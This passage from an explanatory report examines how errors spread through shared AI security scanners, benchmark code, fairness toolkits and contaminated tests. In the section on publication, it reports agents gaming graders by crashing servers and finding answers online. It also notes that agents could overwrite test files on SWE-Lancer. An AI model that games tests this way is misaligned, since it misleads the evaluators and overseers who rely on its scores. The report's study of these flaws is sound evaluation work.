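The notice fairly warns people that an example may lack features a real service needs, such as time limits or a login, but it is a weaker excuse when the example fails at its one stated function. Anthropic described its PostgreSQL server as read-only, so a developer who had read the warning could still reasonably believe that the server would not delete a database.

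### The dispute over local connections

In 2026, a similar disagreement arose over the protocol itself. In MCP's local connection method, called stdio, the AI application starts the server as a program on the same computer and exchanges text with it. A configuration file specifies which command the application runs.

In April, the security company OX Security argued that this was a serious design flaw. Anthropic's official development kits, which other companies use to build MCP products, ran whatever command the configuration contained. If a product let outsiders influence that configuration, an attacker could run any program on the machine. OX Security wanted Anthropic to add restrictions to the kits, because one change there would protect every product that adopted the new version.

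Anthropic declined to change the design. It regarded the behaviour as expected, since a local connection is meant to start a program, and it held developers responsible for checking anything that went into the configuration.

Anthropic and OX Security agree about what the code does but disagree about who should add the check. Anthropic is right that the kit cannot determine which programs a user wants to run, and a developer who builds a product knows much better who can edit its settings. But when many developers have to add the same check, some will forget, and OX Security's proposal would not depend on all of them remembering. A kit could, for instance, accept only a short list of common commands until a developer extends it. This would inconvenience people who use unusual programs and would not stop an attacker who found a way to misuse a permitted one, but it would give some protection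 to products whose developers never thought about the problem.

### The SHA-3 team's own code

Flaws like these can occur even without the haste with which developers adopted MCP when it was new. A much older case involved leading experts and a carefully reviewed standard, SHA-3, which is a method for calculating a file's digital fingerprint. A team of cryptographers designed it under the name Keccak, and NIST selected it in 2012 after a public competition in which other cryptographers spent years trying to break the candidates.

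The designers also published code for their method, and the developers of Python and PHP, two of the most widely used programming languages, included it in their software. In October 2022, the cryptography researcher Nicky Mouha disclosed a flaw, CVE-2022-37454, that had been in the code since January 2011. When the program handled certain very large inputs, it miscalculated how much space it had left and wrote data into memory outside that space. An attacker could use this to crash a program, run code on the victim's computer or make an altered file appear to have the right fingerprint.

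The method was sound, but the program had a flaw in how it managed memory. The competition had tested whether the mathematics could resist attack, and finding memory errors requires a different kind of review. Tests on short messages would not have exposed the flaw either, because the program calculated their fingerprints correctly. Python's and PHP's developers had good reason to believe that nobody understood SHA-3 better than its designers, and they were probably right. But understanding the mathematics did not guarantee that the designers' code was free of ordinary programming errors.

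Copying example code is much safer when someone takes responsibility for the copy. Both languages had active maintainers, who published fixes by the end of 2022, which users received through normal updates. As a result, the flaw did less lasting harm than it might have.

### AI-Infra-Guard

AI-Infra-Guard, an open-source scanner published by the Chinese technology company Tencent, looks for security problems in AI systems. It is a working product, not a reference implementation, but its limits are also easy to miss. It was designed for one operator on a private network, and large organisations now use it.

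*Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) matches the scanner's methods to different parts of an AI system. The scanner checks the software that runs a model by identifying the program and version and comparing them with a list of known flaws. It uses a language model to examine MCP servers and skills, which are packages of instructions and code that give an agent new abilities. It can also hold test conversations with an agent and try jailbreaks on a model.

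AI-Infra-Guard has a web interface with no login. Its developers told Help Net Security (*AI-Infra-Guard*) that it is "a single-operator tool by design". They recommend using a firewall and putting a program in front of the interface that asks for a password or admits only approved addresses. Without these, anyone who can reach the interface over the network can use the scanner, which holds the access keys for every AI model it tests.

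Tencent's *A.I.G*, the project's README, warns that the platform lacks authentication and should not run on public networks. In the June 2026 version, however, this warning was inside a collapsed block headed "More installation options", below the main instructions. Those instructions gave the commands for installing the scanner and the address for opening it, so a user could install and open it without expanding the block.

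The README also includes thanks to users at organisations including ICBC, one of the world's largest banks, China Merchants Bank, China Telecom and Lenovo. The project compiled this list itself and does not explain how each organisation uses the tool. A bank's security team may well run it on an isolated machine, as Tencent advises, and the list contains no evidence that any of these organisations left the scanner exposed or came to harm. But a large organisation rarely has only one operator, and the scanner has no accounts to separate the work of people who share it or limit what each of them can do.

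At least one flaw has made the missing login more of a concern. *CVE-2026-5585*, an entry in the public vulnerability database OSV, describes a fault in version 4.0 that could disclose information about scanning tasks to a remote attacker. According to the entry, the fault is of medium severity and Tencent did not respond when the reporter contacted it. Scan results can be valuable to an attacker because they may list weaknesses that an organisation has not yet fixed.

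### A false alarm rate that depends on the judge

People who adopt AI-Infra-Guard must also choose the language model that judges skills. Yang and colleagues found that models acting as security auditors tend above all to report too many problems, so much of the text in the scanner's instructions covers what not to report. Some models follow those instructions far better than others.

Tencent's developers measured this with SkillTrustBench, a test they built with researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen. They kept the scanner's instructions the same and changed only the judging model. The scanner wrongly flagged between 1.20% and 18.67% of clean skills, depending on the model.

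According to Tencent Zhuque Lab's *SkillTrustBench Leaderboard*, the published scores use a tenth of the full test's 5,520 cases to save money. That subset has 166 clean skills and 390 malicious or suspicious ones. The counts below, for four of the nine models, are the published rates multiplied by those totals.

| Judging model | Clean skills wrongly flagged (of 166) | Risky skills missed (of 390) | False alarms per 1,000 clean skills |
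|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2 | 14 | 12 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 5 | 15 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 | 1 | 66 |
| GPT 5.5 | 31 | 4 | 187 |

With only 166 clean skills, the exact rates are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.3% to 4% for Gemini and about 13% to 25% for GPT 5.5. These ranges are far apart, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. Chance could more easily explain the smaller gap between Gemini and DeepSeek.

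Yang and colleagues say that a better underlying model improves detection without any change to the instructions. The table suggests that the model has to be better at this particular job. GPT 5.5 missed few risky skills but raised almost three times as many false alarms as Claude Opus 4.6, which missed even fewer. An organisation that switched to a newer or more expensive model without testing it could therefore end up with a worse scanner. Tencent built both the scanner and the test, and other organisations may have a different mix of skills.

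The false positive rate at the high end, 18.67%, is the share of clean skills that get flagged. The share of flags that are false also depends on how common risky skills are. Help Net Security misread the rate when it wrote that, at the high end, nearly one flag in five would waste somebody's time. On Tencent's test, where 70% of the skills were risky, only about 7% of GPT 5.5's flags were false.

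Suppose instead that a company scans 1,000 skills and that 50 of them are risky. At the rates in Tencent's test, GPT 5.5 would flag about 49 of the risky skills and about 177 of the 950 clean ones, so nearly four in five of its flags would be false. Gemini would flag about 48 risky skills and about 11 clean ones, so fewer than one in five of its flags would be false. Reviewers would have to investigate more than 220 skills with GPT 5.5 and about 60 with Gemini, and they would find almost the same number of real problems.

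Tencent Zhuque Lab's *Who is the strongest gatekeeper for Agents?* (2026) warns that users who see too many false alarms start to ignore the warnings. A second scanner may not settle which alarms are genuine. The lab cites a comparison of three scanning methods on 67,453 skills from one online marketplace, in which 81.9% of the flagged skills were flagged by only one method and all three agreed on just 0.69%. Some disagreement is natural because the methods check for different things, but users cannot assume that more than one method will flag a real problem.

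A clean result can also be wrong. OSV's *CVE-2026-84809* describes a fault in AI-Infra-Guard that left part of a skill unexamined, so the scanner could report a malicious skill as safe. A better judging model would not have fixed this, because the model never received that part. The developers also told Help Net Security that they had made it harder for text inside a skill to manipulate the judging model, but that they could not rule it out.

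## How errors in shared evaluation and fairness code spread

If a scanner passes a malicious skill, the damage may eventually reveal the mistake, but people rarely notice a wrong test score because it looks like any other percentage. They copy it into rankings and reports alongside correct scores.

Scores can be wrong for different reasons. The code may depart from the published method. It may follow the method, but the test itself may be flawed, for example because the scoring rule rewards an agent for doing nothing. Or someone may apply a sound tool to data or a decision that does not fit its assumptions. In each case, everyone who runs the same code in the same way gets the same error.

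### Agreement between users of the same code

People trust a measurement more when several organisations get the same result. This is reasonable if each organisation could have made a different mistake. Suppose three organisations each write their own version of a test, and each version has a 10% chance of containing a serious error. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three results are wrong is 0.1%, and three different errors would probably give three different numbers. If all three organisations instead download the same version, with the same 10% chance of an error, the chance that all three results are wrong is 10%, and the results will agree.

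The same point can be put as a formula. Organisation i reports

m_i = θ + b + e_i

where θ is the true value, b is the error in the shared code and e_i is the random variation in that organisation's run. If σ² is the variance of the random part, the average of n reports has an expected squared error of

b² + σ²/n

Additional reports shrink the second term and leave the first unchanged. In the shop-assistant example, the student's scorer gave one company a leak rate of 5% instead of 15%, with an interval of roughly 2 to 8%. If ten organisations ran the same scorer on 200 fresh prompts each and pooled their results, they would still get about 5%, but the interval would narrow to roughly 4 to 6%, making them more confident in the wrong figure.

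Abbas and colleagues warn that an error in their own project, Inspect Evals, could spread across the research community, and that central collections could lead everyone to neglect the same abilities.

A single codebase can affect a large share of the published evidence. *HELM Safety*, by Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, describes a Stanford project that ran five safety benchmarks on 24 models. In four of the five, a language model grades the replies, so a fault in the grading could shift many models' results at once. For about half of the models, neither the developers nor the benchmarks' creators had published a result on any of the five benchmarks, so outsiders had little to compare Stanford's figures with.

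### Three versions of MMLU

A 2023 dispute shows how much evaluation code can affect a model's score. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Users noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower on MMLU in Hugging Face's public ranking of open-weight models than in Meta's own paper.

Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the difference to the evaluation code. Meta had adapted the original program written by the Berkeley team that created MMLU, while the ranking used the LM Evaluation Harness, a framework from the non-profit EleutherAI. Hugging Face ran both programs, along with a third from Stanford's HELM project, on the same models.

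| Model | Original code | HELM | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

LLaMA-65B scored highest of these models under two of the programs, but it fell behind Falcon-40B under the Harness. GPT-NeoX-20B got a third of the questions right under the Harness, while under the other programs it did little better than the 25% expected from random guessing.

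The three programs used the same questions but different rules for what counted as a model's answer. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. The original code took whichever of the letters A, B, C and D had the highest probability as the model's answer, so a model could get a mark even if it would have written something else, such as "Zygote". HELM gave a mark only if the correct letter was the model's most likely output overall. The Harness compared the probabilities of whole answers (the letter followed by the option's text). The prompts also differed slightly. For example, the Harness left out the line that named the subject and added the word "Choices".

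Users also found a fault in how the Harness split text into tokens (the units a model reads), which put the LLaMA models at a disadvantage. Volunteers changed the Harness to match the original code, and Hugging Face ran all the models again.

Only part of the discrepancy came from a bug. Comparing whole answers is a defensible way to mark a multiple-choice test, but it doesn't measure the same thing as the original code, and both results were called "MMLU". Rerunning the ranking would not have exposed the problem, since the Harness would have produced 48.8% again. People noticed because Meta had published a different figure from separately written code.

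Once volunteers had made the Harness match the original, agreement between the two became weaker evidence that either was right. Requiring new versions to reproduce the reference results makes comparisons easier, but it also removes disagreements that might have revealed a mistake in the reference. A year after the Harness fix, Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) reported that MMLU scores were still hard to compare. It offered results with standard prompts and published every raw prompt and prediction.

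### Faithful code and flawed tests

With MMLU, people could at least compare the code with an original, but if the original test is wrong, faithful copies reproduce its errors. SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, is a prominent example. Each of its 500 problems comes from a bug that developers reported and fixed in an open-source project. The model is given the bug report and the old code, and it passes if its fix passes a set of hidden tests.

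OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench and removing the flawed ones. But OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) found many flaws that this review missed. OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, with at least six software engineers examining each one. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct repair did not need. For example, one problem's tests required a function named `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had not requested.

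The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI selected, which it chose because its model found them difficult. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500 in the benchmark. If all 82 had been impossible, the maximum score would have been 83.6%. The best reported score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, and someone who did not know about the faulty tests could have mistaken the slow progress for a limit of the models. Every company used the same tests, so similar results from competitors would have seemed to confirm that mistake.

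The choice of problems also made the audit better at finding tests that reject correct repairs than tests that accept wrong ones. Tests that accept wrong repairs are easy to pass, so problems with such tests are more likely to be among the 362 that OpenAI did not audit.

OpenAI also found contamination and advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in a similar way. Later in 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that advice. An automated filter first examined all of the benchmark's 731 public tasks and flagged 286 for review. AI agents supervised by researchers judged 200 of them to be broken (27.4% of the 731). A separate review, in which five engineers examined each flagged task, put the number at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. Both percentages treat the 445 unflagged tasks as sound, so they would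 be too low if the filter missed any broken ones.

The highest score on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3%. If all 200 tasks that the agents rejected had been impossible, no model could have scored more than 72.6%, so models must have passed some of them. Some of the rejected tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete repair could pass. The errors therefore raised some scores and lowered others, so nobody can correct a published result by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

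OpenAI has an interest in showing that its models' failures are partly due to faulty tests. But the SWE-bench Pro audit also reported tests that were too easy, and OpenAI had to admit as a result that its recommendation had been wrong.

Outside researchers have found similar flaws in benchmarks for AI agents. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten popular open-source benchmarks. The researchers checked whether an agent could complete a task only if it had the ability being tested, and whether the scorer passed an agent only if it had completed the task. Seven benchmarks had flaws of the first kind, seven had flaws of the second, and all ten had gaps in how they reported their results. Zhu and colleagues then ran experiments to measure the effects.

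| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (airline tasks) | Some tasks are meant to be impossible, and an agent passes them by leaving the database unchanged | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer | Agents can overwrite the files that contain the tests | An agent can score 100% without solving a task |
| KernelBench | The tests vary the numbers in the input but not its shape or layout in memory | Overstates correct programs by 31 percentage points |
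| OSWorld (browser tasks) | Websites changed after the benchmark's release, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | Understates a leading agent's score by 28 points |

On τ-bench, an agent that did nothing scored 38%, beating one built on GPT-4o, which scored 35%. A faithful copy of the benchmark would give the idle agent the same score, and only someone who thought to test such an agent would find the problem.

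Some benchmarks contain errors that their own checks cannot catch. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) examines tests in which a model has to apply written rules, such as an airline's baggage charges. It traces errors that were present both in the generation of the reference answers and in the replay used to check them. Because both steps shared the same errors, the check could not reveal them. Similarly, three organisations that run the same downloaded code can get matching results that are all wrong.

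The later paper *Automating ML for Science* (2026) tests whether agents can improve on published scientific models. It uses the checklist to report on its own methods and names the lack of a human baseline as its main gap.

### Errors in safety evaluations

MMLU, the two versions of SWE-bench and the ten agent benchmarks mainly measure what models can do rather than how safely they behave, but their results can still affect safety decisions. For example, OpenAI tracks coding ability under its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards.

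CVE-Bench is closer to a safety test, because it measures whether an agent can break into websites through real vulnerabilities. Zhu and colleagues used their checklist to improve it. One kind of attack makes a database pause by sending it the command SLEEP. The benchmark counted the attack as successful if that word appeared in the database's log, even if the database never ran the command. This inflated success rates by 32.5 percentage points. A government relying on the result would have thought the agent more dangerous than it was.

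Errors also occur in tests of how models behave. For *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) planned to measure sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and publicly registered the questions before the experiment. He later realised that they did not test a safety property. He kept them as a test of factual recall and added a different set for sycophancy. The original questions would have run without an error message and produced a percentage for every model.

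The choice of scorer also affected the results. Gringras used a language model to grade open-ended replies. He then rescored them with a rule that looks for typical words of refusal, and found that relying on this rule would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of his five exploratory findings. Gringras also built most of his software with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models he tested. He asks other researchers to repeat the work with software built using a different model, since rerunning his code would not remove any bias that Claude had introduced.

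Keyword scorers make the same kind of mistake as the doctoral student in the shop-assistant example. *When the Defense Writes the Refusal* (2026) compared a keyword scorer with a language model on 246 replies to adversarial prompts. The keyword scorer labelled 29.3% of the replies harmful, and the language model labelled 17.5% harmful. The sample was not random and the language model can also be wrong, so the difference does not show how often keyword scorers fail in general. For several well-known safety benchmarks, only the total counts had survived, so nobody could regrade the old replies. Despite the keyword rule's weakness, the study kept it for the main results so that scoring was consistent across datasets. Other researchers have the same reason to keep using a scorer they know is poor, since results from a better one would not be comparable with earlier work.

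Code written to check safety benchmarks can be wrong too. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes an attempt to audit five widely used benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and BBQ, which tests for social bias. The researchers found five kinds of failure in their own audit code, none of which showed in the numbers the code reported. They present this as a case study and do not claim that other audits have the same faults.

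These cases show that safety evaluations can fail silently. They are weaker evidence that such errors spread, because none shows one faulty scorer passing from its author to many users. Fairness research has a better-documented case of this kind of spread.

### What fairness toolkits compute

AI Fairness 360 (AIF360), which IBM released in 2018, does much the same job as Fairlearn. Both need a model's decisions, the correct outcomes and a label for each person's group. AIF360 has more than 70 metrics, many more than Fairlearn.

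Most of the common metrics use three rates. In lending, the selection rate is the share of applicants who get a loan. The true positive rate is that share among applicants who would repay, and the false positive rate is that share among applicants who would not.

Suppose that a bank's model judges 200 applicants from two groups, and that somebody knows which of them would repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
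|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 50 | 50 |
| Approved | 40 | 40 |
| Approved and would repay | 36 | 26 |
| Approved but would not repay | 4 | 14 |
| Selection rate | 40% | 40% |
| True positive rate | 72% | 52% |
| False positive rate | 8% | 28% |

The model approves the same share of each group, but a reliable borrower in group B has a much lower chance of getting a loan than one in group A. Imagine that the bank accepts any difference smaller than 0.10. With group B treated as the disadvantaged group, four standard metrics give these results:

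- AIF360's statistical parity difference subtracts group A's selection rate from group B's. The result is 0, so the model passes. Fairlearn's demographic parity difference also gives 0.
- AIF360's equal opportunity difference subtracts the true positive rates. The result is −0.20, so the model fails.
- AIF360's average odds difference averages the gaps in the two error-related rates: ½ × [(0.28 − 0.08) + (0.52 − 0.72)] = 0. The model passes.
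- Fairlearn's equalized odds difference takes the larger of the same two gaps, ignoring their signs. The result is 0.20, so the model fails.

All of these calculations are correct. The average odds difference is zero because a gap in one direction cancels a gap in the other. AIF360 also offers a version that ignores the signs, which gives 0.20, but users have to know to request it. If the bank's engineers copied a script that printed only the selection rates or the average odds difference, they would conclude that the model treated the groups alike. Other banks that ran the same script could reach the same conclusion.

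Using every metric does not solve the problem, because a model often cannot pass them all. If π is the share of a group that would repay, then

selection rate = π × (true positive rate) + (1 − π) × (false positive rate)

Two groups with the same true and false positive rates but different values of π must have different selection rates, unless the true positive rate equals the false positive rate, in which case the model is no better than chance at distinguishing people who would repay from people who would not. Somebody therefore has to choose which kind of equality matters for the decision, and the toolkit cannot make that choice.

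### One wrong code table in three toolkits

Even the right metric gives a wrong answer if the group labels are wrong. German Credit, one of the three datasets that fairness researchers use most, describes 1,000 people who borrowed from a bank in southern Germany between 1973 and 1975. One column combines sex and marital status in a single code. According to the table that the UCI Machine Learning Repository published with the data in 1994, code A92 meant a divorced, separated or married woman.

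The table was wrong. The statistician Ulrike Grömping published a corrected version of the dataset in 2019. According to its description in the UCI Machine Learning Repository, *South German Credit*, single men have the same code as women who are not single, so nobody can recover a person's sex from that column.

At least three toolkits have the old table built into their code. AIF360 has a short function that labels everyone coded A92 as "female", and its documentation still lists sex as one of the dataset's two default protected attributes, the characteristics by which it compares people. The *german.credit* dataset in the R package fairml has a "Gender" column made by dropping the marital status. Responsibly splits the original column into status and sex. Because all three follow the same wrong table, a researcher who got the same gap between men and women from each might mistake it for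 a robust result.

A simple example shows how this could distort a result. Suppose a model approves 80% of men and 60% of women. Everyone labelled male is a man, but half of the people labelled female are really single men. The toolkit would report a 70% approval rate for women, and the gap would appear to be 10 percentage points instead of 20. Nobody knows the mixture in the real data, so the correction can't be calculated.

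*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) found that many studies still extracted sex from the column years after the corrected documentation appeared, and advises readers to treat such experiments as "noisy at best". *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) reported that every German Credit study it covered used sex as a protected attribute. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) still groups the codes into male and female, "following prior work". A researcher who follows normal practice can repeat the error seven years after the correction, because earlier papers and popular software both contain it.

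Another error in the 1994 table should have been easier to notice. It reversed the code for foreign workers, so that fewer than 5% of a German bank's borrowers appeared to be German. This did not change the results of numerical tests, because an algorithm's calculations do not depend on what the two values are called. But it could mislead anyone who used a tool to explain why a model had approved a loan, because the explanation would mistake foreign workers for other borrowers and vice versa.

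### Correct results about the wrong thing

Correct code and labels are not enough if the data do not represent the decision being studied. The German Credit data cover only people the bank had already approved, so they contain no information about applicants it turned away. They also overrepresent bad loans, to bring the numbers of good and bad loans closer together. A toolkit can calculate approval gaps from such data, but those gaps do not describe how a real bank treats its applicants.

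COMPAS, another popular dataset, is an imperfect record of who reoffended. ProPublica journalists compiled it to investigate a program that predicts whether defendants in Florida will commit further crimes. It records whether police arrested defendants again, which also depends on where police patrol and whom they stop. An algorithm can therefore have equal true positive rates for Black and white defendants in these data and still treat the two groups unequally when judged by the crimes defendants actually committed. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* explains that such an algorithm is fair only with respect to what the data recorded.

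Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Jatinder Singh of the University of Cambridge compared six open-source fairness toolkits and asked practitioners about their needs through a focus group, an interview and an anonymous survey. They found little guidance on choosing a metric. *The Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits*, Thirunahari's slides about Lee and Singh's 2021 paper, also lists poor compatibility with other tools and inadequate documentation and support. Participants described their difficulties, so the study does not show how many wrong decisions resulted.

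For *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022), Deng and colleagues asked 11 industry practitioners to think aloud while they explored toolkits, then surveyed 54 more. Practitioners wanted help relating the metrics to their own products and discussing the results with colleagues who were not engineers. Those colleagues may be the only people in the company who know that an arrest is not the same as a crime, or that the bank's records leave out rejected applicants.

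For *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (2023), Balayn and colleagues asked 30 practitioners with varied backgrounds to develop a model and describe their methods. They wrote that a toolkit can prompt people to look for unequal results, but can also draw attention away from harms that its metrics do not cover. Practitioners' habits also depended on their training and their organisations, so better software alone may not change them.

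Explanation tools produce similar misunderstandings. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur and colleagues studied two common types. One is a model simple enough to show the effect of each factor as a graph. The other, SHAP, estimates how much each factor contributed to a particular prediction. They observed 11 data scientists using the tools and surveyed 197 others. Many trusted the tools too much or misused them, and few could accurately describe what the graphs showed. Some took a clear graph as a reason to believe the model was sound. Because the participants were professionals, the customers or regulators who receive such graphs are unlikely to do better.

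These studies are small or rely on volunteers, and most predate current versions of the toolkits. Still, they give reason to doubt that users will notice when a tool does not suit their data.

### How people found the errors

Defenders of open source can point out that outsiders found many of these errors because the code and data were public. Hugging Face could compare three versions of MMLU line by line. Zhu and colleagues could run an idle agent on τ-bench, and Grömping could check the German Credit table against other records of the same data. The error in METR's penalty term is less clear evidence, since METR has not said who found it.

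Private tests can be just as wrong. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems, nearly all unpublished, that the research organisation Epoch AI developed with funding from OpenAI. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The following month, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12. By then, companies had been quoting scores on the old version for more than a year. Outsiders could not have checked the unpublished problems, and they learned of the errors because Epoch looked for them and reported them. An owner who did neither could go on publishing wrong scores. Because outsiders can't check private tests, nobody can say whether they contain more errors than public ones.

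The public examples do not show that outsiders find errors quickly. The wrong table for German Credit was online for 25 years before it was corrected, and SWE-bench Verified was public for 18 months before its own creator published the audit. Publication also made the errors easier to copy. The corrected description of German Credit and the AIF360 function that contradicts it are now both public, but a user who loads the dataset with the default settings still gets a column labelled "sex".

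## What publication reveals to attackers and to the models under test

Publishing a safety tool lets outsiders find its mistakes, but it also lets attackers study a filter and companies train models on a test. A model can also be exposed to the test's answers on the web. Developers therefore often publish only part of a safety tool.

### What each part gives away

| Part of the tool | What a reviewer gains | What somebody else could gain |
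|---|---|---|
| Code that runs the test | Can check the prompts, settings and calculations | Usually little |
| Test items | Can judge whether they are fair and relevant | Can train a model on them |
| Answers | Can find wrong ones | Can score highly without the ability being tested |
| Scoring rule | Can find replies that it marks wrongly | Can aim at the rule instead of the behaviour it stands for |
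| Detection threshold | Can work out how much a filter misses and how much it blocks by mistake | Learns how sensitive the filter is |
| Undisclosed vulnerability | Can confirm and repair it | Can exploit it until users install the repair |

The code of a framework such as Inspect is the safest part to publish, because knowing how a program sends prompts and collects replies doesn't help a model answer the prompts. Publishing a scoring rule can be dangerous, often because the rule is weak. In the shop-assistant example, a company that knew the student's rule could train its assistant to start every reply with "I can't share", and would then pass the test however many addresses the assistant gave away. If the student had searched each reply for the address instead, she could have published her rule with little risk, because the simplest way to satisfy it is to keep the address private.

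Hiding a weak rule may not protect it either. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched old test logs at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation for agents that had cheated. In at least 4.8% of logs on the centre's internal CVE-Bench, an agent succeeded by crashing the target server instead of exploiting the intended vulnerability. Hamin and Edelman call this grader gaming. They also found solution contamination, in which a model finds information that gives away the solution. This accounted for successes in at least 0.3% of logs on Cybench, where agents had looked up answers online, and 0.1% on SWE-bench Verified. An agent can discover a gap in a scorer by trial and error without reading the code, so developers should close any gaps they know of.

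### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers have long dealt with a similar problem. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. The modern form of Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should stay secure even if an enemy knows everything about it except the key.

The principle suits encryption because a key is short, random and easy to replace. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, and if the design is sound, knowing how it works does not help an attacker narrow them down. Other experts can therefore examine the design for weaknesses, and a stolen key endangers only what that key protected. If security depended on a secret design, a single leak could force every user to replace the software.

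In a test with fixed questions, the questions serve as the key, but they are much harder to protect. The tester has to show them to the model, often by sending them to its developer's servers, and *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that this can expose the whole dataset. Replacing the questions is expensive and makes new scores harder to compare with old ones. Unlike random keys, new questions can also resemble old ones, so a model trained on the old questions may well do better on the new ones.

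A learned filter blocks content based on numbers set during training, and every copy with the same settings has the same weaknesses. If a company publishes those numbers, anyone can study the filter on their own computer without the company noticing. The filter has no key or password that the company can change to restore secrecy, so the company may have to retrain it.

But secrecy gives a filter only limited protection. The law professor Peter Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, compares hidden defences to a pit covered with leaves. The pit may catch the first intruder, but later ones will know where it is. Secrecy therefore works badly against people who can attack repeatedly and share what they learn, as they can with firewalls and packaged software. A hidden camera stays secret for longer, because an intruder can walk past it without learning anything.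 Swire was writing long before chatbots, but a public chatbot's filter resembles the pit, since users learn something from every refusal. A monitor that records suspicious behaviour for staff to examine later is more like the camera, so its owner has more to lose by publishing the details.

Disclosure can also help defenders. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, concludes that disclosure helps them most when many outsiders use the same defence and nobody can inform only the friendly ones or order them all to install a fix. These conditions fit an open filter that thousands of small companies run, but they don't fit a threshold that one company has set on its own servers well, because only that company can change it.

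### Five routes to a contaminated score

Contamination occurs when test questions or answers are in a model's training data or within its reach during the test. The usual remedy is to keep the questions private. But Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, argue that this blocks only the first of five routes:

- **Direct:** the model has trained on the questions themselves, perhaps in a translated or reworded form.
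- **Derivative:** the model has trained on the documents behind the questions. A private genetics test based on published case reports may measure only whether a model remembers the reports.
- **Temporal:** the model has trained on data from after the event that the test asks it to predict, so it already knows the outcome.
- **Distributional:** the questions are new, but they follow a pattern so common in the training data that the model can answer without the intended reasoning. Its score may fall if someone changes the names and numbers.
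- **Acquired:** the model finds the answers during the test, in leftover files, on the web or by breaking out of the test environment.

A benchmark's author cannot rule out in advance the contamination that a model acquires during a run, because it depends on what that model can reach in that run. For agents that search the web, *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes search results that reveal a benchmark's name or question numbers, pages that reveal a question's context, and pages that contain both the question and its answer. Anthropic lowered Claude Opus 4.6's multi-agent score on BrowseComp from 86.81% to 86.57% after finding 11 "unintended solutions" and rerunning those problems with the leaks removed.

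The effect of publication on scores varies. Cruz and Aji (2026), in *LLM Olympiad*, cite an experiment in which researchers wrote new school mathematics problems, called GSM1k, to match a popular public set, GSM8K. The accuracy of some models in the Phi and Mistral families was up to 13% lower on the new problems. By contrast, *GIM* (2026) compared 47 model configurations on the public and private parts of one benchmark and found almost no difference. The two sets of scores correlated at about 0.97, and no model did conspicuously better on the public questions. GIM's public questions may have been too new for the models to have trained on, whereas GSM8K had been online for years.

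Readers can rarely tell which routes to contamination a tester has blocked. Angulo and colleagues had two coders examine how 38 system cards, benchmark papers and outside evaluations reported a score. Only 5% gave full details of controls against direct contamination, and none addressed all five types. The coders often disagreed, so the percentages are rough. Angulo and colleagues propose attaching a short form to every score. Testers could answer "unknown" on the form, because outsiders can't search a closed model's training data.

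### METR's public and private tasks

METR has published some of the tasks in its time-horizon tests and kept the rest private, so it can check whether models do better on the public ones. About 15% are public: 1 of the 66 very short tasks, 28 of the 157 in HCAST (a varied set of mostly longer tasks), and all five in RE-Bench (which tests AI research skills). The published versions include a request not to train on them.

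METR recalculated each model's 50% time horizon using only the private tasks. Most horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10%, some up and some down. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The 80% horizons generally changed more, and many recent models did somewhat worse without the public tasks.

Training on the public tasks could have caused such a fall, so METR asked Anthropic, which said it had not trained on any of them. METR also ran its own simple checks and found no sign that the model had memorised RE-Bench.

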